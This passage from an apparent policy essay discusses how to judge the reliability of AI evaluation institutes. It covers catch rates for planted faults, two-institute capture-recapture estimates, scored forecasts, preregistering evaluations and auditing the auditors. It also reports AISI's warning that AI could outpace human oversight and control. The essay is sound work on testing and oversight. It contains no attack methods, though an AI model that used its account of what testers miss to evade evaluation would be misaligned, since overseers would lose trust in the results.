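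A trial needs many planted faults to give a precise answer. If testers find 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. In the earlier example, that range would mean a 2 to 7% chance that a model which passed was dangerous. Real dangers may also be harder to find than planted ones, because someone has to imagine a fault before planting it.

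### A second institute

Another way to estimate the catch rate is for two institutes to test the same model without sharing findings. Suppose AISI finds 20 flaws and CAISI finds 15, including 10 that AISI also found. AISI has found 10 of CAISI's 15 flaws, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If AISI's 20 flaws are two thirds of the total, the model has 30 flaws. The two institutes have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

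This is a simple form of detection-controlled estimation, and it fails in the same way. If both institutes use the same software and the same published tricks, they will find mostly the same flaws. With 14 flaws in common, the calculation puts the total at 21, so nothing appears to be left to find, even if both missed others. A second institute is most useful when its staff use different methods.

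A second test also makes a clean result more reassuring if it can catch dangerous models that the first test misses. If two independent tests each catch 60% of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous would fall from 4% after it passes one test to under 2% after it passes both. If the second test misses exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 4%.

The second institute also needs access, and the White House showed in September how quickly AISI can lose it. CAISI could repeat AISI's tests, but outsiders would not learn whether the results agreed while CAISI's publications are halted.

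### Forecasts that somebody checks

An institute that understands AI models should be able to predict what they will do next. Outsiders can score its predictions if it gives dates and probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If AISI gives a 70% chance that a model will solve a new range by June, it scores 0.09 if one does and 0.49 if none does. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so an institute should beat that over a few dozen forecasts.

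AISI would probably not have scored well on Zero Energy. According to Constantin, AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI has also repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. A good forecaster should be wrong in both directions. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, five in a row would be upward only about 3% of the time.

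Some of AISI's measurements already imply a forecast. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model should match GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks between March and June 2027. AISI could run each new open model on Zero Energy and publish the date when one succeeds.

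Forecasts of harm are much harder to score. If an institute forecasts a 1% yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, ten years without one are consistent with that forecast and also with a forecast of 5%.

### Counting fixes and publishing results

Flaws that developers fix are an institute's closest equivalent to tax collected. They are evidence of useful work, because developers rarely spend time fixing problems that aren't real. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

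The number of vulnerabilities AISI finds each year is an ambiguous measure of its performance. If it found 30 one year and 10 the next, developers might have built safer models, AISI might have lost its best testers, or a developer might have given it less access. The share of fixes that withstand a new attack three months later would be more informative, and a developer could not improve it by patching only the exact attack that AISI reported.

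Published reports let other people look for mistakes. Security specialists can argue about Zero Energy because AISI described the network and admitted the router error. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but did not release it, so specialists cannot scrutinize it in the same way. Governments have good reasons to hide the details of an attack, but less reason to hide how many runs a tester carried out or what counted as success.

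An institute could still mislead by publishing only its most striking results. Medical researchers guard against this by registering trials before they start. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. AISI could similarly register each evaluation when it begins and add the outcome later, hiding the model's name for as long as security requires.

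Someone also has to check the examiners' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for private AI evaluators, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Each year that board reviews a selection of company audits. In 2023 it found that accountants had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But accounting is centuries old and has settled rules, so it would be unsafe to assume that AI evaluators do better.

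### What AISI told the prime minister

AISI has openly acknowledged that today's safety techniques have serious weaknesses, and that nobody has good evidence that they will be enough for much more capable models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote this in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the main points. The institute also believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this.

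These statements are about the techniques developers use to keep models safe, but they also matter for testing, because a government learns whether a safeguard works mainly by having someone attack it. A safeguard that holds against today's testers may not hold against a more capable model, and nobody can test this until that model exists.

Ministers should also consider that AISI has a reason to exaggerate. A tax office can justify its budget by pointing to the money it raises, whereas an AI evaluation institute's best argument for its budget is that the danger is growing. The evidence from 2026 suggests AISI wasn't exaggerating, since models kept doing better than it had predicted. But those forecasts were about what models can do, and AISI has no comparable record of forecasting whether people will keep control of them. It could start one in its next letter by stating how likely each danger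 is to occur by a given date, so that a later prime minister can check the warnings against what happened.
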